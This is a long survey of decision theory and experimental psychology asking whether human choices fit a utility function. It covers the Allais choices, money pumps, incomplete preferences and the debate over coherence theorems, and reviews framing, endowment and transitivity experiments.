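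Much of the argument rests on this principle. It is attractive if rationality is about how a person's attitudes fit together, since that fit does not depend on whom the person happens to meet. If rationality is instead about coping with the life one actually has, the principle is less attractive, because whether cyclic preferences are a problem then depends partly on whether people in fact lose money through them, which is an empirical question.

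Another argument against cyclic preferences involves no exploiter. If the dean offers all three contracts at once and lets the candidate take one, the candidate will prefer one of the others to whichever they take. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1964 that this inevitable regret is itself a sign of irrationality. His argument does not depend on trades, payments or plans, so a critic who regards exploitation as mere bad luck still has to answer it.

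### The Allais choices

Cycles violate transitivity. The best-known challenge to independence is a pair of choices that Allais devised and Savage (1972) restated in dollars in *Foundations of Statistics*. In the first choice, Gamble 1 is $500,000 for certain, and Gamble 2 is a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, Gamble 3 is an 11 per cent chance of $500,000, and Gamble 4 is a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000. Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

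No utility function fits both preferences, for the same reason as with Allais's francs. The first preference requires 11 per cent of the utility of $500,000 to exceed 10 per cent of the utility of $2,500,000 plus 1 per cent of the utility of nothing, and the second requires the reverse.

Savage, a statistician and a founder of modern decision theory, had these preferences himself when he first saw the choices. He then imagined carrying out the gambles with a hundred numbered lottery tickets.

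| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

The choice within each pair matters only if the winning ticket is between 1 and 11, and in that case the two pairs are identical. Savage decided that he would rather have the $500,000 than a 10-to-1 chance of the larger prize, so he changed his preference to Gamble 3 over Gamble 4. He felt that he had corrected an error, which he compared to one a car buyer might make. Someone buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio because $2,228.41 seems hardly more, then realises that they would never pay $93.85 for a radio if they already had the car.

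The table is persuasive, but it relies on a version of independence. Someone who thinks the contents of tickets 12 to 100 matter, because they determine whether $500,000 is certain, can look at the same table and keep their original preferences.

### How common the pattern is

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed data from about eighty experiments and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". The share of people who showed Allais's pattern ranged from 3 to 63 per cent. Three experiments John Conlisk published in 1989 show how much the result depends on the experiment's design.

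| Conlisk's experiments | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern | Consistent with expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary prizes in the millions, usual wording (236 people) | 43.6% | 6.8% | 49.6% |
| Same prizes, gambles described in three steps (212 people) | 10.8% | 17.0% | 72.2% |
| Small real prizes (49 people) | 4.1% | 6.1% | 89.8% |

Across all the experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues found the Allais pattern about twice as often with imaginary prizes as with real ones. It was also more likely when the middle prize was close to the top prize. How the probabilities change within a pair matters too. Going from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 moves eleven tickets from the $500,000 prize, ten to the top prize and one to winning nothing. When experimenters divided the tickets evenly between those two outcomes, the reverse pattern, Gamble 2 over Gamble 1 and Gamble 3 over Gamble 4, tended to be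 more common. In one experiment with an even division, 44 per cent of people showed the reverse pattern and only 4 per cent showed Allais's.

This supports expected-utility theory less than the word "fragile" suggests, because the reverse pattern also violates independence. Counting both patterns, the share of people whose choices violated the theory ranged from 5 to 74 per cent across cases. Some of these violations must be due to carelessness, since a person who answered at random would be inconsistent half the time. But random answers would produce the two patterns equally often, and in Conlisk's first experiment one was more than six times as common as the other. The evidence suggests that many people violate independence systematically in some settings, but that most people do not in others, especially those with small real stakes.

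### A pump in two stages

Since Savage's table assumes what it is supposed to support, defenders of independence have looked for a pump. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* builds one for a simpler pair of choices, also derived from Allais. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with a coin toss in front of it: heads pays nothing, and tails leads to the first choice. (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reviewed 143 versions of this simpler test and found that its results, too, depend heavily on the design.)

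An experimenter shows the person a switch. In position A it gives them the certain million if the coin lands tails, and in position B it gives them the 90 per cent chance of $5 million if the coin lands tails. The switch starts at A. Before the toss they pay a penny to move it to B, because they prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The coin lands tails. Now they prefer the certain million, so they pay another penny to move the switch back. They are two pennies poorer than if they had never touched it. If the coin had landed heads, they would have won nothing and lost one penny.

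A person who looks ahead avoids this version too, since there is no point in paying to move a switch that they will soon move back. Gustafsson has a version that works even on someone with foresight. The switch starts at B, and the experimenter offers to lock it there for a penny. If the person declines and the coin lands tails, they may move the switch to A for free. They know they would move it, which would turn the whole gamble into a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. They prefer the 45 per cent chance of $5 million that they get by locking the switch, even after paying the penny. So they pay to keep the switch at B, though they could have left it there for free.

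Savage's gambles need a slightly different arrangement, because we cannot tell from his two pairs whether the person would prefer $500,000 for certain or a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. Gustafsson's pump for this case starts with a coin toss that gives the person Gamble 3 on heads and Gamble 2 on tails. After the toss, the exploiter offers to replace Gamble 3 with Gamble 4, or Gamble 2 with Gamble 1, for $2. Someone with the Allais pattern will accept either offer. Before the toss, their chances were 5 per cent for $2,500,000, 50 per cent for $500,000 and 45 per cent for nothing. The replacements give the same overall chances, so the person will have paid $2 for the odds they started with.

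If they foresee this, they will pay $1 before the toss to prevent the later offers, because they would rather pay $1 than $2 for the same odds. But they would have paid nothing if they had refused every offer.

Resolute choice is also possible here, and perhaps a little more appealing. The person could say that having lived through the risk of the toss affects how they feel about the next risk. Mark Machina defended a view of this kind in 1989. Gustafsson accepts that an outcome's value can depend on earlier events, but not on something that merely might have happened. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* concedes more, granting that someone may value the feeling of certainty for its own sake and that this does not fit into expected-utility theory. It then asks whether one minute of that feeling is worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million.

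Conlisk's second experiment casts doubt on the third premise, which requires preferences to stay the same throughout. A two-stage pump presents the gambles in steps, and when Conlisk did that, the share of subjects showing the Allais pattern fell from 44 to 11 per cent. Many people who show the pattern when the gambles are presented whole might therefore lose it once the pump began, and so keep their money.

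### What the pump is for

Money pumps are arguments that rationality requires coherent preferences, and defenders of coherence offer them to show that violations matter. The claim that human beings lack a utility function is separate and needs only the violation, because no utility function represents anyone who really has both of the Allais preferences at the same time. If resolute choice worked perfectly, a resolute person with the Allais pattern would never lose money, but there would still be no utility function for their preferences among Savage's four gambles.

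Savage wrote that the theory makes factual predictions, "many of which can easily be observed to be false", but he defended it as a guide to how one should choose. However, he also wrote that anyone who still has the Allais pattern after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle it violates. Allais went further and spoke of an "experimental definition of rationality". Mongin (2019) takes this to mean that experiments can help determine which principles of choice are rationally binding, as well as which ones people follow.

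Even if every premise holds, the pumps described so far do not establish all of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. A person who prefers A to B and B to C, but has no ranking of A and C, violates transitivity without having cyclic preferences. They have no reason to accept the dean's third offer, because they do not prefer C to A. To rule out such preferences, Gustafsson first needs a separate pump for completeness, and that pump is more controversial.

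## Incomplete preferences and the dispute over coherence theorems

Leaving two options unranked looks much less like a mistake than preferring three options in a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person, here called Hannah, could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better to her. If she found them exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better of the two. But adding $100 to the lawyer's pay leaves her as undecided as before, so she doesn't find them equally good. She prefers the legal career with the extra $100 to the same career without it, and she ranks neither version against the career in music.

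In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, uses the small-improvement test to separate indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots, each holding ten one-dollar bills, will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar comes with the egg. A gap can have a width, since a much larger sum might settle the choice.

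Hannah has to choose something, but her choice need not reveal a ranking, or indifference if she tosses a coin. People can also choose arbitrarily between options they cannot rank. An indifferent person stops tossing coins as soon as one option improves, whereas someone who cannot rank the options may keep tossing.

Hannah may have a ranking and not know it, which is harder to rule out. One reader of Thornley's post used to toss a coin for decisions that weren't worth much thought, and ignored the result if it was disappointing. The disappointment was evidence of a hidden preference. Some gaps in a person's preferences would close this way, and others would close if the person knew more about the options. It is not obvious that all of them would, since a complete ranking would require an exact salary, to the cent, at which Hannah ranks law equal to music.

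Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, applies the test to careers in accounting and skydiving and concludes that such options are comparable after all, by a fourth relation, "on a par". A utility function can represent neither parity nor incomparability, because one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. Music's number would have to equal both the law's number and the higher number for the law plus $100, so Hannah has no utility function that covers these three options.

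*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a harsher example, the choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The paper cites experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have incomplete preferences, and concludes that utility functions are at best approximations.

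### What the theorems prove

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a large family of "coherence theorems" shows that people whose choices fit no utility function must be defeating their own purposes somewhere. In one of his illustrations, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges explains these trades, which leave her with 5 apples and 1 orange, a loss of 3 apples. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that his illustrations are only intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. For proofs, he points to the mathematical literature, especially Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

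Thornley went through the theorems that people usually cite and found that none of them has the advertised conclusion.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they meet certain conditions | Any link to loss |
| Dutch book arguments | Bets can guarantee a person a loss if and only if their degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Any condition on preferences |
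| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Preferences and loss |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects utility with avoidable loss. But its proof begins with numbers assigned to the results of a policy, and nobody can assign those numbers for Hannah. Money pumps also concern loss, but they are arguments with debatable premises. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so if the pump for completeness fails, the others are left with an unsupported premise. He cares about this because people in AI safety had used the supposed theorems to predict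 that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility.

Several readers objected. One of them, habryka, thought the title was plainly wrong because the theorems exist and concern coherence. By the same reasoning, habryka argued, one could say there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions can fail. The dispute is largely about a label. Thornley replied that people may use the label as they like, but there would still be no theorem to support the claim about loss.

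Yudkowsky replied that whenever someone had no ranking of two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the person would have no preference on which to base an objection.

### The pump for completeness

This is in effect the money pump that Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 and Gustafsson later developed. Hannah has an offer of the legal career with the extra $100 (A). She can exchange it for a place in an orchestra (B), and then exchange that for the legal career without the $100 (A-minus). She does not rank B against either A or A-minus, so her preferences permit both exchanges. If she makes them, she ends up with A-minus, even though she prefers A and could have kept it.

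Hannah is in a better position than the dean's job candidate, whose cyclic preferences forced a payment, because she can stop at either step without acting against any of her preferences.

Gustafsson tries to rule out this escape. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still ahead, so taking A-minus over B cannot be irrational, whatever Hannah gave up earlier. But he also holds that the two exchanges together are irrational and that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice, so the mistake must be giving up A. He concludes that an agent must keep A whenever the alternative is to move on to a choice between B and A-minus, and he uses this rule to build a money pump in which incomplete preferences do force a loss.

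Gustafsson's rule is hard to believe in ordinary cases. A reader of Thornley's post imagined someone with no ranking of apples and bananas. This person can take a banana now, or wait and choose between an apple and a slightly worse banana. The rule requires taking the banana now, though the person could wait and take the apple.

Thornley rejects the premise that only the options ahead matter. He proposes a policy of never taking an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Hannah has given up A, so she refuses A-minus and joins the orchestra. She does have grounds to object to Yudkowsky's second swap, because A-minus is worse than A, which she could have kept. This policy is easier to defend than resolute choice because Hannah does not prefer A-minus to the orchestra, whereas the dean's candidate had to refuse a contract they preferred to the one they held.

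If her strict preferences are transitive, the policy can make her act against them only if she did not foresee her later options. Suppose she gave up A and now must choose between B and C. The policy conflicts with her preferences only if it rules out B, because she likes B less than A, and leaves her with C, which she likes less than B. By transitivity, she also likes C less than A, so she would not have given up A had she known she would face this choice.

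The policy needed one change. Suppose Hannah turns down a safe job for a gamble she prefers, and the gamble goes badly. She should be free to accept a slightly worse version of the safe job, but the policy as stated forbids it. Thornley agreed to limit the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the person turned down the better option.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal version called Dynamic Strong Maximality. People who follow it compare whole plans, discard those that their present preferences rule out, and choose any remaining plan that was not already worse than another available plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that they never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when chance affects the results. Instead of transitivity, the proofs require only that no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next,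 contains a strict preference. The dean's candidate doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### What the policy costs

People who follow the policy have to remember what they turned down, and they may choose differently from someone with the same preferences and options but a different history. Under the policy, a stranger who was never offered A can take A-minus over the orchestra, but Hannah cannot.

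They also need to know what offers are coming. Suppose that Alice has a gap between apples and oranges: she would not give up an orange for 3 apples, or 2 apples for an orange. Someone offers her 3 apples for her orange, and later offers her an orange for 2 apples. If she refuses both offers, she misses a free apple. Yudkowsky insisted in the exchange with Thornley that missing free gains is self-defeating too. If Alice had known about both offers, Petersen's rule would have forbidden her to refuse both, because accepting both is better. But if she had valued an orange at 2.5 apples, she would have accepted both without knowing what was coming. Complete preferences do better in this example, although, as Thornley points out, they don't solve the problem of false expectations in general.

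The policy may also gradually complete the preferences it is meant to leave incomplete. Each time Hannah turns something down, she commits herself to refusing everything she likes less than it. Thornley concedes that after enough varied decisions she would have to act as if her preferences were complete, though this could take a very long time or never happen. Charlie Steiner argued that such a person would then look to an observer like someone with a utility function. Something similar may happen psychologically, since people tend to think better of whatever they have chosen. Another reader suggested that this tendency makes them more consistent over time.

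Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that has no ranking of hay and water. The mule arbitrarily picks a plan to go to the hay and carries it out, so once it sets off we can predict where it will end up, even though it didn't prefer hay. Petersen also proves that if no new options turn up, choices among the initially acceptable results stay arbitrary, and that unexpected new options can remove only some of this freedom. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected that the mule still completes its preferences, only at the start, because it picks a plan and from then on behaves as though its preferences were complete. Wentworth has a point about predicting behaviour, but Petersen's description of what the mule wants seems better, because the mule could have gone the other way without acting against any preference.

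### A set of utility functions

If one function cannot represent Hannah's preferences, several may. The simplest case has two, one weighted towards income and the other towards music.

| | Weighted towards income | Weighted towards music |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 6 |
| Law plus $100 | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Music | 8 | 9 |

Hannah prefers one option to another only when it has the higher number in both columns. She prefers law with $100 to law without it, but has no preference between music and either of them. The numbers exactly represent this small-improvement pattern.

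Economists have proved theorems of this kind for gambles. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, drops completeness from a standard list of conditions and obtains a convex set of expected-utility functions, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, use a simpler representation, with an upper and a lower utility for each option. They devise a test that can reject the hypothesis that everyone in a population has complete preferences, and apply their methods to votes in Ohio's 2018 mid-term elections. Representing each option by a range of utilities loses some detail, however. If people rank two options only when their ranges don't overlap, Hannah would probably have no ranking of the law with and without the $100, though she obviously prefers it with the money.

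Representing preferences with a set of utility functions has an odd consequence for gambles, which Lederman (2023) illustrates with another fruit example in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. A consumer is offered two trades. One gains them 4 apples and loses them 2 oranges, and the other gains them 4 oranges and loses them 2 apples. They have no ranking between either trade and keeping what they have. Suppose a coin toss decides which trade they make, so that on average they gain one apple and one orange. Suppose also that one of their utility functions counts an orange as worth 3 apples, and the other counts an apple as worth 3 oranges. On either function, one trade is worth −2 and the other 10, so the toss is worth 4, compared with 0 for keeping what they have. The consumer should therefore prefer the toss, even though it can only result in one of the two trades, and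 they prefer neither to what they have now.

Lederman thinks it reasonable to deny that anyone should prefer a gamble when they prefer none of its possible results, and shows that this principle conflicts with independence if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. Dropping completeness therefore gives some reason to doubt independence, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Lederman also quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms and found it hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

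### One person as a committee

John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, models a person as a committee whose members each have their own utility function. One member wants pepperoni on the pizza, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto any change. The pepperoni member blocks a swap from pepperoni to mushrooms, and the mushroom member blocks the reverse. The person therefore keeps whichever topping they have, without being indifferent between the two or swapping back and forth. Wentworth argues that any preferences without cycles, over a finite number of options, fit some committee of this kind, and he conjectures that most human behaviour approximately fits one too.

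Wentworth also extends the model to people whose choices depend on where they came from. Someone may prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. He treats New York reached from Washington and New York reached from Philadelphia as two separate states. As with Herb's Fiat shares, unlimited splitting would let the model fit any behaviour.

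Four years later he changed his mind about whether such a committee would last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that its members would agree to give up some of their vetoes. Their example is a pizza that the two of them share, with these utilities:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they don't rank anchovy against either, which is again the small-improvement pattern. Suppose that half the time they hold mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and half the time they hold anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. John vetoes the anchovy and David vetoes the pepperoni, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they agree in advance to waive both vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. John's average rises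 from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5. They now act on a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can waive the vetoes at random, with the odds set so that they eat anchovy as often as before.

This is the best answer to Thornley, because the gain exists by the standards of the incomplete preferences themselves. Wentworth and Lorell admit gaps in the argument. Their committee members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and the members must expect the same offers. The contract is also less clearly an improvement than it looks on average, because it improves only the odds. Whichever offer comes, the pair as a whole has no preference between the pizza they get with the contract and the one they would have had without it.

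Philosophers disagree about whether better odds of this kind are enough. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the view that a person must prefer a gamble that offers better outcomes with the same probabilities. On the rival view, a person may decline that gamble if declining cannot lead to an outcome they like less. The contract is therefore compulsory only on the first view. It also helps only people who don't yet know what they will be offered, so Hannah, who already knows which careers are open to her, gains nothing by agreeing to a price for music.

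A committee can also decide by majority vote instead of by veto. Maurice preferred Rome to the mountains, home to Rome, and the mountains to home. Three parts of him voting by majority could produce those preferences.

| Part of Maurice | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | Home | Rome | Mountains |
| Easily bored | Mountains | Home | Rome |
| Proud | Rome | Mountains | Home |

Each part has a consistent ranking, but majority voting among them produces Maurice's cycle. The timid and proud parts prefer Rome to the mountains, the timid and bored parts prefer home to Rome, and the bored and proud parts prefer the mountains to home. If each part had a veto instead, Maurice would have no preferences among the three holidays and would keep whichever he had booked.

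The voting rule therefore determines which condition fails. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) describes a related contrast in people who have several estimates of the odds. If such people count one gamble as at least as good as another only when every estimate supports that ranking, their preferences are transitive but may be incomplete. If one supporting estimate is enough, their preferences are complete but may be intransitive. The committee picture alone cannot establish that human preferences are free of cycles, because it is an empirical question whether conflicting brain systems behave more like members who can veto or members who vote.

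### Which inconsistencies a gap can excuse

Incomplete preferences could excuse much behaviour that looks inconsistent. Someone with no ranking of a mug and a pen may refuse to swap either for the other and keep whichever they have. Someone with no ranking of two careers may choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Their choice may even depend on how the options are described. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) argues that giving up completeness allows for rational framing effects. If Hannah has no ranking of two careers, a description that emphasises music can tip her choice without contradicting any of her preferences.

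Gaps can also produce choices that look like a cycle. Hannah might pick the orchestra over the law with $100, then the law without the $100 over the orchestra, and then the law with $100 over the law without it. Only the last of these choices expresses a preference. Thornley's policy would stop her from making all three in a row if they were real exchanges, but she loses nothing by making them in a questionnaire.

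Incomplete preferences cannot explain a true cycle, in which every choice expresses a preference. No set of utility functions can represent such a cycle, because no single function can. The same is true of the Allais choices, if the person really prefers the gamble they choose in each pair. Treating one of the two choices as a gap in the person's preferences would remove the difficulty, but the person would then have to accept that they might just as well have chosen the other gamble in that pair.

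A person with incomplete preferences has no single utility function over the options concerned, even if the incompleteness is excusable. To show that preferences are cyclic rather than incomplete, an experimenter would need people who repeatedly make the same circular choices and mind when someone reverses one of them.

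## What experiments show about the consistency of human choice

A person who takes an apple over a pear on Monday and a pear over an apple on Tuesday may not care much which they get. Their valuation of each fruit varies slightly and randomly from day to day around a stable average, and this variation, called noise, is enough to reverse a close decision. If the person instead takes whichever fruit is at the front of the bowl, their choices are context-dependent, meaning that their valuations change systematically with how the choice is framed, what other options are available or the state they are in at the time.

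Noise in people's choices is a smaller problem than context-dependence for the claim that people have utility functions. If choices are merely noisy, one set of numbers can still describe a person's average valuations, and will predict most of their choices between options that differ greatly in value. But no single number describes an option that someone reliably values highly in one setting and much less in another. Experimenters can often distinguish the two because noise produces reversals in both directions, while context-dependence mostly produces the reversals one would predict from the change of setting.

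### Wording, ownership, hunger and prices

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose to save 200 for certain. Another group chose between the same two programmes, described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

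Each person saw only one version, so the experiment did not show that any particular person was inconsistent. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently after reading the other version. A utility function over numbers of deaths must rank the certain programme and the gamble the same way whether the question mentions survivors or deaths. Redescribing the outcomes does little to defend the idea of a utility function here, because the same people live and die in both versions. A better defence is that some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Their beliefs about the programme would then differ between the versions, though their values might not.

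Ownership also changes how people value things. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to some students and asked at which prices they would sell them. Other students, the choosers, got no mug but could pick either a mug or a sum of money. Both groups faced the same decision, since everyone would go home with a mug or with cash. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12, and the median chooser valued it at $3.12.

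If giving up a mug is painful, we can count it as a different outcome from never having had one. The resulting utility function assigns numbers to gains and losses instead of possessions, and an experimenter can change which outcomes count as losses by handing out mugs. Another explanation is that preferences are incomplete, and people who can't rank two options may keep whatever they have. But choosers start with neither the mug nor the money, so if they couldn't rank a mug against any sum from about $3 to $7, they should pick arbitrarily, and their median should be near the middle of that range. Their median was close to the $2.87 that a third group, the buyers, would pay for a mug out of their own money, which suggests that owning the mug raised its value.

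In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen studied how a person's momentary state affects their choices. They asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose either fruit or an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar or crisps, for delivery a week later. Some workers chose soon after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when they were hungry. Delivery was also set for one of those two times. The percentages choosing an unhealthy snack were as follows.

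| | For delivery when hungry | For delivery after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

A chocolate bar may be worth more to a hungry person, so the difference between the columns is not a sign of inconsistency. The difference between the rows is harder to defend, because people who were hungry when they ordered were 16 to 22 percentage points more likely to choose an unhealthy snack, although that hunger would have passed long before the snack arrived. On the day of delivery the experimenters let people choose again, and many who had ordered fruit took something unhealthy instead.

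A person's ranking can also depend on how they express it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1;
- a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

In one experiment, students were shown pairs of bets, each made up of a safer bet and a long shot at a larger prize. In one pair, both bets were worth about $4 on average. The students first chose between the bets in each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Random error would also have led many students to choose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safer bet, but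 144 never did this. A likely explanation is that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment in 1979, hoping to explain the effect away, but they found it with real money too.

Taken at face value, these answers form a cycle. Suppose someone prefers the safer bet to the long shot, but prices the long shot at $6 and the safer bet at $4. Since they prefer $6 to $4, their prices imply that they also prefer the long shot to the safer bet. But the cycle appears only when we combine choices with prices, and a person could have one consistent ranking when choosing and another when pricing. To find out whether preferences are cyclic, experimenters have to ask the same kind of question throughout.

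### Cycles or changes of mind

Tversky tried this in 1969, in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, with five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky showed the chances as slices of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to ignore such small differences and take the larger prize, and so prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But the difference in chances between a and e is too large to ignore, so they would prefer e to a. The preferences for the dean's three contracts form the same kind of cycle.

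Tversky selected eight people from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cyclic preferences, and asked them to choose between the gambles in each pair 20 times. He presented other gambles in between so that they would not remember their earlier answers. He counted a person as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time, and concluded that some had cyclic preferences.

*Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, shows what is wrong with this method. In their example, a student meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places. In 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. By Tversky's standard, her preferences are cyclic. But she always picks the place nearer to the room where she has just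 taught, and she teaches near the alumni centre on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. Her ranking is transitive on each day. The cycle appears only when we combine the days, just as Maurice's cycle appeared when three consistent parts of him voted.

To allow for such people, Regenwetter and colleagues use a mixture model, in which a person always has some transitive ranking, but the ranking may differ from one choice to the next. Each possible ranking has a probability, and the probability of choosing A over B is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B.

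The model may seem able to fit anything, but it limits how the percentages can combine. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time. They rank B above A at most 10 per cent of the time, and C above B at most 10 per cent of the time. That leaves at least 80 per cent of the time when they rank A above B and B above C, and so, by transitivity, A above C. If they choose A over C only 70 per cent of the time, no mixture of transitive rankings can explain it. The general rule, called a triangle inequality, is

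*P*(A over B) + *P*(B over C) − *P*(A over C) ≤ 1.

For this person, the left-hand side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which violates the rule. The adviser's total is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just allowed. Tversky's standard misclassifies both. The adviser counts as intransitive, while the other person passes because they choose A over B, B over C and A over C more than half the time each.

When there are at most five options and people must always pick one, the mixture model requires only that the triangle inequalities hold. Regenwetter and colleagues tested these inequalities on Tversky's data. Six of his eight people violated at least one, but small violations can arise by chance in 20 choices. Only one person's violations were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and another's were borderline. They also reanalysed 107 datasets pooled across people and found significant violations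 in four, about as many as chance would produce.

They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students, using his gambles at 2007 prices, a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as film rentals. Two of the 54 tests showed significant violations. Chance could easily produce that many, but both came from the same student, each with a *p*-value below 0.01. That would be a strange coincidence, so the student may really have had cyclic preferences.

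The results also show why counting cycles is misleading. Each student's answers to a set of gambles contained 200 triples of choices that could form a cycle. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would average 50 cycles, because a quarter of random triples are cyclic. The student with the significant violations had 29 cycles among Tversky's gambles. Another student had 55 in the second cash set but no significant violation, so that student may have cared very little which gamble they got.

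*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (Yu, Dana and Kable, 2022) applied the same test to 43 people choosing among artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. Some had brain damage that made their choices more variable. All but five or six of the 129 tests were consistent with the mixture model (the paper's total and its counts for each group differ by one). Five of the violations involved gambles, more than one would expect by chance from the 43 tests with gambles. If some people do have cyclic preferences, they seem likelier to show them when weighing a prize against a probability than when choosing between chocolate bars.

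Other evidence is more favourable to Tversky. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, review six replications of his task. They find that a model in which people compare two gambles one feature at a time, as Tversky supposed, describes most individuals well. In many cases, people's majority choices also form the cycles that the model predicts. As the adviser's case shows, majority cycles do not prove that anyone had a cyclic preference at any moment. But a mixture of rankings could produce many different patterns, so cycles in the direction Tversky expected are some evidence for his account. However, *Risky Decision Making* lists three studies, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues, that tried to replicate his pattern and did not find it.

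The mixture model may also be too lenient. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts it with a model in which people keep the same preferences throughout a block of questions but sometimes answer by mistake. Someone could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in half of the blocks, and have the opposite cycle in the other half. Overall, they would choose each option in a pair half the time, so they would satisfy every triangle inequality even though their preferences were cyclic in every block. An experimenter could detect the cycles only by looking at which answers occur together. Asking each question twice per block also lets the experimenter estimate how often people answer by mistake.

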